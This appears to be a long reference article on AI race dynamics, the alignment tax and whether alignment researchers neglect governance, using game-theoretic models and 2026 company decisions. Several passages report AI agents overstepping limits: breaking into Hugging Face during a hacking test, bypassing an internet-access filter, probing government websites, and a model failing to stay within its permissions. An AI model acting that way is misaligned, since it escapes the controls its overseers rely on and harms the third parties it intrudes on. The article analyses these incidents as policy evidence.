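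Competition is therefore part of the technical problem. A researcher may spend three years making a training method cheaper because she expects companies to ignore an expensive one. Her publications would look the same as those of a colleague who had never thought about companies. Casper's test, which is based on what people work on, would wrongly classify her, along with her colleague, as acting as if alignment were sufficient.

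Her reasoning only partly answers the critics, though. Getting companies to accept the remaining tax is governance work, and Christiano's own division implies that someone has to do it unless the tax falls to zero. How far the tax has to fall before companies will accept it depends on the competition between them.

### The tax and the race together

The race model has no separate term for the tax. The extension that follows is this reference's own and does not appear in *Racing to the Precipice*. It multiplies the speed cost of safety by a factor k, so that a team's score becomes c − ks. Lowering safety by ε now raises the chance of winning by kε/m, and the same steps as before lead to

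s = m/(nek)

again with a maximum of 1. The extension is less of a change than it looks. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which uses the same race model, interprets m as the difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe. On that reading, halving k is the same as doubling m.

The table gives the level of safety that teams choose when m is 1 and nobody knows anyone's capability.

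| Change | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| None (e = 1, k = 1) | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Halve the tax | 1 | 0.4 |
| Halve enmity | 1 | 0.4 |
| Halve both | 1 | 0.8 |

With two teams, a discovery that halves the tax removes the danger. With five, the same discovery leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster, and the tax would have to fall to a fifth of its original size before all of them took full precautions. So an excellent technical result can do little for safety if too many hostile teams are in the race.

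The tax, enmity and the number of teams all enter the formula in the same way, so halving any one of them has the same effect. The formula therefore doesn't favour governance over technical work. The best one to work on is whichever is easiest to halve, which the formula doesn't measure. It also shows that each kind of work makes the other more effective. Among five hostile teams, halving the tax adds 0.2 to safety. If diplomacy had already halved the enmity between them, it would add 0.4, so alignment researchers who want their results to matter have reason to hope that diplomacy succeeds.

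The model is also consistent with the view that technical work could be enough. As k approaches zero, safety reaches 1 for any number of teams and any degree of enmity the model allows. If alignment put a team at no disadvantage, competition would not stop anyone from using it. The dispute is then about how small that disadvantage can become, although people could still misuse obedient systems even with no race.

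The model leaves out laws and customers. Each team chooses once, without seeing what the others do, so nobody can bargain, retaliate or learn from an accident. In the model, safety only slows teams down, but some alignment techniques make a product better. For those, k would be negative and competition would encourage their use. The teams in the model also know exactly how much danger each choice of s involves. Real developers don't, and one that overestimates its own safety will take more risk than it intends.

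In the model, each team is also a single decision-maker. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that several prominent safety researchers, including members of OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned from leading laboratories in 2024 over concerns that commercial deadlines were taking precedence over safety. People inside one company evidently wanted different values of s. The resignations are also evidence against the idea that technical researchers don't notice competition, since these researchers gave it as their reason for leaving.

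### When safer methods make companies bolder

In the extension, teams use the whole benefit of a technical advance to increase safety. Until they reach full safety, the speed they give up is k × s, which equals m/(ne) whatever the tax k is. Halving k therefore doubles their safety and leaves their speed unchanged. Real companies might prefer to take some of the benefit as extra speed or power.

Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe built a model in which this happens. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* introduces the model with a hypothetical puzzle. Researchers make a breakthrough that lets people align many AI systems with a fairly small loss of performance, and every company and government learns about it. The puzzle is why the systems that companies deploy several years later are as risky as before.

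The explanation is *risk compensation*, which means taking more risk because an activity has become safer. A cyclist with a helmet may ride a little faster, which usually uses up only part of the helmet's benefit. But AI companies, unlike people cycling to work, are competing with one another. If a new method makes powerful systems less dangerous, a company can use it to build a still more powerful system at the old level of danger, and may feel it has to because its rivals can do the same.

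In a hypothetical case, a cautious company can deploy a modest system with a 5 per cent chance of disaster or a powerful one with a 30 per cent chance, and it chooses the modest one. A new safety method then cuts the risks to 2 and 12 per cent. The company now considers the powerful system worth the risk and switches to it, so the chance of disaster rises from 5 to 12 per cent even though both systems are safer. If the method had cut the powerful system's risk to 4 per cent, the company would still have switched, but the overall risk would have fallen slightly.

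A reckless company that was already deploying the powerful system has nothing more dangerous to switch to, so the risk falls from 30 to 12 per cent. Modeling Cooperation places such a company at the *performance boundary*, where further gains in performance are too expensive to pursue. A safety improvement always reduces risk there. Further from the boundary, small improvements may achieve nothing, and only large ones are sure to help. If the safety work itself leads researchers to discover more powerful systems, the boundary moves, and companies again offset some of the safety gain by taking more risk.

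In the model that Trager and his co-authors built, a safety improvement can increase total risk, rather than just bring a smaller benefit, only if it works at every level of performance and a particular mathematical rule decides who wins. Modeling Cooperation considers this combination highly unlikely in practice, so critics of alignment research would be unwise to rely on this result.

Safety improvements can raise total risk more easily in the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), where two competing states gradually learn about a dangerous technology. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands fairly well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. Making the most powerful version safer directly reduces risk, but it can also tempt a state that was holding back to deploy it. If the temptation is just enough to change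 that state's choice, total risk jumps. Once the technology is safe enough, further improvements reduce risk again.

Small safety improvements are more reliably helpful when enmity between states is high. States that badly want to beat each other are already deploying the most dangerous version, like the reckless company, so almost any safety improvement helps. Between states on better terms, an improvement has to be larger before it reliably reduces risk. But higher enmity never makes the race itself safer.

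This conflicts with the table above, where technical work did the least good among many hostile teams. The models disagree because they make different assumptions about what developers do with a technical gain. In the race extension, developers use it to improve safety. In the models of Trager and his co-authors, they may use it to gain more power, unless they are already pushing power as far as they can. Whether fierce competition makes alignment research pointless therefore depends on the kind of race. If frontier companies are already pushing performance to the limit, these models give good reason for more alignment research. If the companies are holding back because they fear their own systems, a partial solution to alignment could encourage them to stop.

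*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models how the price of computing power affects the trade-off between safety and performance. Developers in the model divide their spending between safety, which determines the chance of disaster, and performance, which determines how well they compete. A government can therefore change how much developers spend on safety by changing the price of chips, even if its policy doesn't mention safety.

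None of these models is based on much data. They show that a safety breakthrough can fail to make deployed systems safer, but not how often that will happen. Modeling Cooperation concludes only that AI safety research is plausibly extremely important and that technical research alone may not be enough.

### Whether rivals can hold back together

If racing leaves everyone worse off, the competitors might agree to stop. Whether they can do so depends on what each would gain by breaking the agreement, and people who model the race disagree sharply about this.

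The most familiar version is a prisoner's dilemma, which Herd used to describe the owners of AGIs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use one in *Against racing to AGI* to represent the view they oppose, that a country should try to reach AGI before its rivals. If neither of two countries races, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country gets more by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 instead of 3.

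Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this gets the payoffs wrong. They argue that racing makes losing control of AI and nuclear war more likely and gives safety researchers less chance of success, all of which harm the winner too. Suppose these dangers reduce the value of racing alone from 4 to 2.5. If a country's rival holds back, the country now does best by holding back as well, because that is worth 3. If the rival races, racing is still the better choice. Each country's best choice therefore depends on whether it trusts the other to hold back, which makes diplomacy and inspection far more useful than they are in the prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that racing may be warranted against an opponent certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible and point out that a country can influence what its opponent does.

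People also disagree about how much a country would gain by winning. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports fears that a state with superintelligence could find and destroy its enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers. It also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's attempts to do this. If Fearon is right, countries have less to gain by winning and can more easily hold back. The paper adds that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence, so the United States could create the race it fears.

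The conclusions of two more pessimistic models follow partly from their assumptions. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes two economies that each value their own AI capability minus some multiple of their rival's. Alignment slows the growth of capability, so each economy keeps alignment to a minimum. But the economies' objective gives no weight to a disaster. A government that didn't care about disasters would neglect alignment even without a rival, so the model is little help in predicting how a government that feared disasters would behave.

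*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models two players who care about a catastrophe but race anyway, however large it is. The catastrophe would hurt both players whoever goes first, so it doesn't affect either player's decision to go first. This reasoning seems sound if waiting only lets someone else launch, but it fails if waiting makes the rival more willing to wait too.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) allow for that possibility in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. They wrote it after Amodei had called on companies to slow AI development so that safety research and institutions could catch up, and they asked when companies interested only in profit would slow down without a government forcing them. In their model, two firms choose how fast to advance, from a complete pause to full speed, and can change their speed at any time. A safety threshold, which might represent the progress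 of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a steady rate that is slower than the firms' full speed. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, there is some risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits.

Firms race when the risk is low. When it is high, they keep pace with safety, and a firm that gets too far ahead pauses until safety or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, both patterns are stable. With the same technology and danger, firms will race if they expect to, but can sustain restraint if they expect it.

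The risk must be worryingly high before two firms gain from slowing to the pace of safety. Suppose their profits grow by 20 per cent a year when both advance at full speed, and safety advances half as fast. Keeping pace with safety lowers their profit growth by about 10 percentage points a year. On Fudenberg and Koh's formula, if the risk above the threshold is constant, pacing together is at least as profitable as racing together only when that risk is at least about 10 per cent a year. The firms in the model count only their own lost profits. A public that also counted its own deaths would want them to slow down at a much lower risk, which is a strong reason not to leave the decision to the firms.

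Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain in this model, because the firms give up less by waiting for it. But racing remains an equilibrium at some levels of risk, even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms possibly can.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. If a company can develop a better model in secret for six months, it can build a large lead before its rival responds. This seems to contradict the finding in *Racing to the Precipice* that teams are safer when they know less. But teams in that older model choose once and can't react, so they can only use what they know to decide how much to cut safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies watch each other for years and can use the same knowledge to check that nobody is cheating. This seems closer to how AI companies behave. Checking may be difficult, however, because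 AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, as Rendall and colleagues note, and because tests of its capabilities are often unreliable.

Competition is only part of the reason a company might take too much risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the pressure to race into impatience for future benefits, the harm a developer imposes on others, and the contest itself. A company with no rivals could still be impatient, and the public would still bear much of the danger. Governments would still have to deal with those problems if the race ended.

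### What the companies did in 2026

Companies had put safety work second before 2026. OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured, but broke that promise, according to a press report cited by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024. Computing power used for safety research cannot also train the next product, so this is roughly what one would expect from the race model. But a company can also close a team because of a personal quarrel or a change of plan.

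Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling the dangers of more capable models, offers clearer evidence because it explicitly takes competition into account. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

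In *Racing to the Precipice*, when every team knows every other team's capability, the leading team takes precautions in proportion to its lead. A company that will pause only when it is well ahead behaves similarly. It is least likely to pause in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

Anthropic's change to its pledge is evidence for the critics' view that competition can override a safety commitment, even at a company that takes catastrophic risk seriously. It is poor evidence that people at Anthropic think alignment is sufficient, because a company that believed a technical solution would settle everything would not need to mention its competitors' progress. We also can't tell from the new wording whether Anthropic would have kept the old pledge. A company that promises to stop while others continue may abandon that promise as soon as keeping it puts it at a disadvantage.

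Six months later, OpenAI and Anthropic did pause some of their training. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

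OpenAI went further in September. After an agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and put questions to an outside chatbot, the company said it would pause other training, testing and use of tools for its most capable models, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents in the summer, when agents probed American government websites.

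These pauses are hard to reconcile with the view that competition makes restraint impossible. The companies gave up training time during a race, and no law seems to have forced them to. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* implies that they would have carried on training.

But the pauses were short or partial, and they followed actual incidents. In the race models a disaster hurts every team equally, whereas a break-in by a company's own agents hurts that company first, by damaging its reputation and exposing it to lawsuits. The company therefore has a selfish reason to stop after a break-in, but much less reason to stop for a danger that hasn't yet appeared and would mostly harm other people. This makes the pauses weak evidence about how companies would respond to the catastrophes that worry alignment researchers most. The pauses were also too brief to show what a company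 would do if its rivals used the time to overtake it.

OpenAI probably gave up more by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, said that the company shelved the release after the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests. OpenAI withheld a finished or nearly finished product because of what looks like an alignment failure, even though it was racing against competitors.

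The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is weak evidence that companies will accept the alignment tax, because an agent that exceeds its permissions is also a bad product. A bank doesn't want an assistant that moves money without authorisation, and it will choose a rival company's assistant if that one behaves. For such faults, the tax may be low or even negative, and competition pushes companies towards alignment. The harder case is a model that customers like and that seems to work well, but that its developer suspects of hiding its real goals. Delaying that model would lose the company sales without pleasing any customer, and the Astra decision gives little idea of what OpenAI would do in that case.

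A company that shelves a public release can still use the model itself. Its rivals can then see less of what it has, which Fudenberg and Koh found makes restraint harder to maintain. Outside inspection could help. On 29 September, six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for internal controls and outside auditors. Auditors who report only to a company's own board may improve that company's conduct, but its competitors would still have to guess whether it was holding back.

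## What would count as neglect

Alignment researchers can spend their whole careers on alignment without neglecting governance, as long as other people work on it. Byrnes made this point by comparing alignment with virus laboratory safety, where some people invent strict containment and others press for its use. He complained that the Wuhan Institute of Virology, his example, was still studying potential pandemic viruses at biosafety level 2, two levels below the strictest. He added that some people should argue against doing the research at all while its risks outweigh its benefits, and that others should try to stop terrorists from starting a pandemic on purpose.

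Biologists distinguish biosafety, which manages accidents and errors, from biosecurity, which prevents deliberate misuse. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* argues that work on AI's biological risks has concentrated on misuse and that accidents should get more attention. So people who worry about a technology can also have the opposite imbalance to the one Casper describes.

The forum post *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* finds the differences between the two dangers more compelling than the similarities. One difference is that an AI, unlike a virus, might try to deceive the people who inspect it. But Byrnes only needs the analogy to show that inventing a precaution and getting it adopted are both necessary, and that different people can do them.

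Casper agreed that it is good to have level 4 laboratories. But the comparison can't refute his complaint that the companies' focus on alignment is out of proportion to its usefulness, because it leaves out how many people each job needs. If a thousand engineers were designing better airlocks and only three people were checking whether laboratories closed the doors, the engineers' work would be useful, but too few people would be checking the doors.

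### What one more person adds

Byrnes's own description of the problem offers a way to compare the jobs. To avoid extinction, he wrote, humanity must either (A) never build artificial superintelligence, or both (B) come up with adequate practices for building it safely and (C) ensure that the relevant parties follow them. He thinks all of these are very hard. If A, B and C stand for the chances of achieving each, and the steps are independent, the chance of success is

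A + (1 − A)BC

because B and C matter only if somebody builds the system, and then both have to succeed. Byrnes gave no numbers. Suppose, purely for illustration, that A is 0, B is 0.5 and C is 0.2.

| Change | Chance of success | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | |
| Raise B by 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Raise C by 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.025 |
| Raise A by 0.05 | 0.145 | 0.045 |

Raising C does more good than raising B because an improvement in either gets multiplied by the other, and B is the larger number. Raising A does the most good because it doesn't require B or C. But this comparison assumes equal improvements, which may take very different amounts of work. Byrnes could accept the whole table and still think that almost nobody can raise A.

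Suppose a researcher could raise B by 0.05 but, because she has no talent for politics, could raise C by only 0.01. Her technical work would improve humanity's chances by 0.01 and her governance work by 0.005, so she should stay in technical work. She should move only if she could raise C by more than 0.02. Nobody changes humanity's chances this much alone, but dividing all the improvements by a thousand doesn't change the comparison.

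A funder may be able to choose between training an engineer who would raise B by 0.05 and, for the same money, training a lawyer who would raise C by 0.05. The lawyer would do two and a half times as much good. If funders all keep training engineers, each engineer will be right to do technical work, but the field will still divide its people badly between the two kinds of work. Most of the blame would then belong to those who decide whom to recruit and pay.

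One objection is that the formula counts a well-run project as a success even if its owners use the result to seize power. Adding a factor D, the chance that they don't seize power, makes the total A + (1 − A)BCD. If D is 0.5, the gains from raising B and C both halve, so the choice between them doesn't change. The gain from raising A increases slightly, to 0.0475. Raising D becomes another task, and most of that work is in governance.

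### Whether the steps are independent

The table assumes that B can rise while C stays the same, which is doubtful. Cheap precautions are easier to get people to adopt, so research that raises B to 0.55 might also raise C from 0.2 to 0.23. The chance of success would then rise by 0.0265, a little more than the gain from governance work. If companies instead respond by building more dangerous systems, as in Modeling Cooperation's account of risk compensation, and C falls to 0.18, the chance of success drops slightly, to 0.099. A change of 0.02 or 0.03 in C is enough to reverse the ranking, and nobody can estimate C that precisely.

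Reducing how much usefulness a precaution sacrifices may not do much for C by itself. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* treats that loss as an important predictor of whether a precaution is politically feasible, but possibly not the main one. It also helps if outsiders can check that a company is using the precaution, because a law requiring it is hard to enforce otherwise. And Modeling Cooperation lists a lack of regulation among the conditions that make risk compensation worse, so laws may protect the benefits of technical work as well as add to them.

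*Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, a forum post written after the break-in at Hugging Face, uses a simple model in which companies have commercial reasons to make their systems safer and spend money on this until another dollar would earn more elsewhere. If an outside researcher does work that they would have paid for, safety ends up roughly where it would have been. The post therefore favours policy advocacy, methods of verifying treaties, and ambitious alignment research with little immediate commercial use.

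The post's second, more uncomfortable argument is that visible accidents frighten companies and governments into doing more about safety, so work that prevents small accidents may also prevent the response to them. The post tentatively concludes that companies should not yet adopt some methods of controlling untrustworthy AI, because the methods would hide useful warnings. This seems reckless unless one is confident that the accidents will stay small and governments will respond well. The first argument is better, though it has limits too. As the post grants, it matters that people who care about catastrophe do the work, because others might hide a problem in a way that produces a deceptive system.

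### When specialists should move

A group can sometimes do more good when one member takes a job he is worse at, so the usual defence of specialisation, that people should do what they are good at, can be wrong for a group. 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* gives an example. Carlie would do 2 units of good in research and 7 in outreach, while Dave would do 1 and 4. If there is plenty of room in outreach, both should go there. But if the group needs only one person in each job, and a second would add nothing, Carlie should do outreach and Dave research, even though Dave is better at outreach and Carlie is better than him at research. This gives a total of 8 units, compared with 6 if they swapped.

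A field full of engineers may be in the same position. If half the work is governance and 70 per cent of the people are better suited to technical research, some of the surplus researchers should probably move to governance, starting with those who would lose the least by switching. The commenter who told Casper that their skills counted most in technical research may well have been right. But if everyone in the field gave the same defence, nobody would fill the governance jobs.

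Dave's sacrifice makes sense only if Carlie responds to it. If he insists on doing outreach whatever she does, she should do research, where she adds 2 units instead of nothing. A researcher deciding whether to leave alignment similarly has to guess who would replace her and what that person would otherwise do. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* points out that taking a job someone else in the community would have taken still has value, because it frees that person for other work. The same reasoning is less comforting inside a frontier company. If a safety researcher saves the company money, it may spend the savings on racing faster.

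### When a small field is a neglected one

If few people work on governance, the reason could be that more people would achieve little. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* estimates the value of extra effort by multiplying three quantities: how good it would be to solve the problem, how much of it doubling the effort would solve, and how little effort it gets now. The framework counts a lack of effort in a problem's favour only if people are ignoring the problem for bad reasons. For example, few scientists try to prevent ageing, partly because many believe it is extremely hard.

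80,000 Hours thinks returns usually diminish logarithmically, so each doubling of effort does about the same amount of good. This gives Casper's demand for proportion an exact meaning. Suppose doubling technical work does u units of good and doubling governance work does v. If x people do technical work and y work on governance, the good done by one more person is proportional to u/x in technical work and v/y in governance. The best division makes these equal, so x/y = u/v.

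Under the illustrative figures above, if doubling either kind of work raised its chance of success by 0.1, u would be 0.02 and v would be 0.05. Governance should then have roughly two and a half times as many people as technical work. If doubling governance work raised C by only 0.02, v would be 0.01, and technical work should have about twice as many people as governance. A field with twice as many technical researchers as governance researchers would therefore be neglecting governance in the first case but dividing its people sensibly in the second. Judging neglect from a headcount also requires some estimate of what extra people would achieve.

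The answer also depends on how broadly one defines the problem. AI governance looks crowded if it includes every privacy lawyer and competition official, and almost empty if it includes only specialists in treaties on superintelligence. The size of alignment likewise depends on whether it includes the thousands of engineers who make commercial models follow instructions but don't think of it as safety work. 80,000 Hours usually leaves out such indirect effort and allows for it when judging how much an extra person could achieve. That is reasonable, but anyone comparing governance with alignment has to do it for both.

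### Scoring what researchers say

Alignment researchers' public statements are the main evidence of what they believe, but "she talks about governance" can describe anything from a polite mention to a career change. The four-level scale below distinguishes these cases, using invented examples.

| Level | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | The speaker explains how to make AGI safe without mentioning laws, institutions or competition | "Once we can supervise systems smarter than we are, we'll be safe" |
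| Mentioned | Governance comes up, but nothing in the speaker's plan depends on it | "Policy matters too, of course" |
| Necessary | The speaker says that AI could still go badly if alignment succeeded and governance failed | "A perfect method is no use if the leading company skips it" |
| Acted on | Governance changes what the speaker recommends or works on | A researcher leaves the laboratory to help draft a safety law |

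Byrnes's comments to Casper reach the "necessary" level, and MIRI's move into governance reaches "acted on". Essays and talks about how to make AI go well are worth scoring, but papers on the internal workings of a model usually aren't, because governance is outside their topic and leaving it out isn't evidence of neglect.

The highest level doesn't always refute the sufficiency claim. A researcher may campaign for a pause only because she thinks alignment needs more time and that solving it would be enough. She has acted on governance without saying that governance would still be needed after alignment succeeded. Anyone using the scale should therefore record the reason for a statement as well as its level.

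Choosing whom to score is harder. Byrnes supported his case with the people he could think of, who are probably the ones who speak most often, and a critic could easily assemble a different list. It would be fairer to settle the list before reading any statements. It might include everyone who published an alignment paper at one conference, or everyone with "alignment" in their job title at three companies on a given date. If the list is too long, a random sample would do. One person would then find each listed person's latest general statement about what a good outcome requires, and remove the name before someone else scores it. People who have made no such statement would count as unknown, because their silence doesn't show that they leave governance out.

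Searching by name is also better than searching by subject, because a search for "alignment researchers on governance" mostly finds researchers who discuss governance. Following the same people for several years would deal with the membership problem in Casper's definition. Someone who did alignment research in 2022 and moved to policy in 2024 would stay in the sample, so her move would count as evidence.

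Signing an open letter counts as "acted on" if the letter makes a recommendation. According to IFP, an American think tank, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed one in July 2026 that called for the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Such letters are useful evidence, but the signatories chose themselves, and the total alone doesn't show how many work on alignment or how many of their colleagues refused to sign.

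Statements by famous researchers are also a limited sample of the field's views. They are useful evidence of what the field's leaders were telling everyone else, but a graduate student may believe something quite different.

### Technical work that serves governance

Researchers who test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon do technical work. The model's developer can use the result to retrain the model, and a regulator can use it to block the release. The field's apparent balance between alignment and governance could change depending on which group these researchers are counted in.

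*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall, Casper and colleagues, 2024) defines technical AI governance as technical analysis and tools that support the effective governance of AI. The definition includes methods for assessing models, giving outsiders access to them and verifying developers' claims. It excludes technical work aimed directly at making systems safer, except where that work supports governance, so whether work counts depends on its purpose.

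Others draw the border elsewhere. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, from the Singapore AI Safety Institute, puts evaluations under risk assessment, separate from the development of trustworthy systems. Soder and Wei, in *Second Workshop on Technical AI Governance Research*, include safeguards and access controls as well as evaluations. Soder also co-wrote the 2024 paper, which draws a narrower border, so even the people who use these terms most use them loosely.

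A sensible rule is to classify work by who uses the result. It is alignment if it mainly changes how developers train their models, and governance if it mainly lets an outsider check or enforce something. Work that does both belongs in a separate category, which anyone comparing the two fields should count first as alignment and then as governance. If only one of those counts looks lopsided, the comparison is weak evidence of neglect. Organisations are harder to classify because one organisation can do both kinds of work. Apollo Research tests models for dangerous behaviour, but the 2026 publications on its *Global Policy* page include a memorandum on the access that evaluators need and an essay on misaligned AI as an insider threat.

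Methods for verifying international agreements fall more clearly on the governance side, although engineers have to invent them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers how the United States and China might check each other's compliance with an agreement. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and install cameras. Alternatively, they could work out roughly where a chip is from how quickly it answers servers around the world, provided nobody can steal its secret key. To keep chips out of a large training run, engineers could restrict the data going in and out of a group of, say, 128 chips. The connection would be fast enough to answer users' questions but too slow for the group to train efficiently with others.

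The same research can serve both A and C. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) relies on such methods to stop anyone from building a superintelligence too early. Where the methods can't give enough assurance, its draft terms require the owners to switch the chips off and allow checks, by inspectors or other approved methods, that the chips stay off. Scher and Thiergart also suggest training AI systems to refuse to help break international agreements. They think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years' work, but that it might be as hard as alignment itself for much more capable ones. In that case, progress on B would directly help with C.

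MIRI's technical governance team works on verification and on technical criteria for halting dangerous development, in order to make laws and treaties enforceable. Casper's test is based on the kind of work people do, so it might misclassify some of these researchers as people who think a technical solution is enough.

Even so, a field could hire many verification engineers and still neglect governance. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) divides an international agreement into its rules, the institutions that enforce them and the technical mechanisms they use. It covers only the mechanisms and sets aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) find six largely independent ways for states to check compliance, half of which depend more on people, such as whistleblowers, than on chips. Reuel and colleagues warn that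 solving every problem on their list would not solve AI governance. Someone still has to negotiate the treaty and persuade a government to sign it, so counts of governance staff should separate the people who do this work from the engineers.

The technical part may also be short of effort. The organisers of a Washington conference for policymakers and researchers concluded in *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2026* (2026) that evaluations, standards and safety frameworks were falling behind what governments expected of them. People who build such tools have an interest in saying so, but the claim is easy to check against what existing laws require.

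### What would support or refute each claim

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Most people in a fixed sample say that solving alignment would be enough, or can name nothing else that would be needed | Most name a condition that would remain after alignment was solved |
| Conduct | When free to choose, most donate, vote, advise students and pick employers as if institutions didn't matter | Many fund governance, change jobs because of it, or support laws that bind their own employer |
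| Neglect | One more good hire or grant would do more in governance than in alignment | It would do no more in governance, or less |

The table omits some popular evidence. A job title doesn't show what someone actually does, for the reason Byrnes gave. Taking a job at a frontier company is also ambiguous, because a researcher might go there to earn money for advocacy, to work on the most capable models, or because she doesn't think the race matters. Her reasons would count as evidence, and so would what she did when the company opposed a law she thought necessary.

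The neglect claim is the hardest to test because nobody can observe the good that an absent person would have done. Employers can estimate this roughly. 80,000 Hours suggests asking an organisation how large a donation it would accept in place of a particular candidate, and how much better that candidate is than the next one available. If governance groups consistently named larger sums than alignment groups, and their next candidates were much worse, that would suggest a shortage of people in governance. But each group would be judging the value of its own work, and a small policy institute might name a low figure because it has never had much money.

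## What alignment researchers said before 2023

Byrnes told Casper that alignment researchers talked about governance and races "all the time these days", but he did not describe what they had said before. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) quotes an earlier comment by Byrnes, who thought that trying to slow AGI research through regulation would fail. Someone can believe this without believing that alignment is enough. People who have given up on policy and people who think it unnecessary may both spend their careers on alignment, so only what they say can show which view they hold.

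The four-level scale from the previous section (absent, mentioned, necessary, acted on) helps compare the best-known texts of the period, most of them by leading figures.

### Early plans

*Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a chapter in an Oxford University Press book on global catastrophes, calls for research on "Friendly AI", meaning AI whose goals are good for people, before anyone builds a system that can rapidly improve itself. The chapter sorts strategies for reducing risk by how many people have to cooperate. A unanimous strategy, such as a ban that every laboratory must obey, fails if one laboratory defects. A majoritarian strategy needs most of a large group, such as a country's voters, and Yudkowsky thought this could work if its supporters had decades. A local strategy needs only one group with enough talent, will and money.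 He thought Friendly AI might be a local strategy, because one careful project could be enough if the first self-improving system far outpaced the rest.

The chapter considers institutions but gives a reason for not relying on them, so it is rated "mentioned". Rivals matter more to the plan, which works only if the careful project finishes first.

Yudkowsky's institute described its purpose more broadly. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues wrote in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, aimed to reduce the risk of catastrophe from an "intelligence explosion", I. J. Good's 1965 idea that machines able to make themselves smarter would soon leave human intelligence far behind. Diplomacy could have been part of that work. But MIRI's 2014 technical agenda, by Soares and Benja Fallenstein, is about mathematical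 problems, such as how a system should reason about more capable successors, how to make it accept correction, and how it could learn what people value. It offers no programme for dealing with rivals or governments.

The agenda is a technical paper, so it isn't worth scoring, but it is evidence of what MIRI, a small institute with a very broad aim, chose to work on. MIRI later changed its focus.

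Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, gave competition much more space in *Superintelligence*, also published in 2014. Most of the book is about how a superintelligent system could escape its makers' control. Bostrom, who had helped build the race model in *Racing to the Precipice*, argues in a later chapter on strategy that rivals in a hurry will invest too little in safety. He recommends collaboration, which would reduce the hurry, let projects share ideas about safety, make violent conflict less likely and spread the benefits more widely. He also proposes that developers commit to building superintelligence only for the good of all humanity.

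Bostrom also discussed the fatalist argument that cutting funding for a dangerous field is pointless because somebody, somewhere, will do the research anyway. Grace quotes his account of scientists giving this answer to a policymaker who proposes such a cut, and she reads him as rejecting it. His "technological completion conjecture" is that humanity will eventually obtain every important capability unless research effectively stops, but it leaves open when and in what order. So a society that will have both superintelligence and good methods of controlling it can still try to get the methods first.

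*Superintelligence* meets the "acted on" standard because competition changes what Bostrom recommends. This counts in the alignment community's favor if Bostrom belongs to that community, which Byrnes's definition allows and Casper's probably doesn't.

### Promises to cooperate

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, held a conference at Asilomar in California that produced 23 principles for AI. One is that teams developing AI should actively cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety standards. More than a thousand AI and robotics researchers signed the principles. Because this one is a recommendation about competition, the signatories technically qualify as "acted on", but signing required no sacrifice and no one was responsible for checking whether they followed it.

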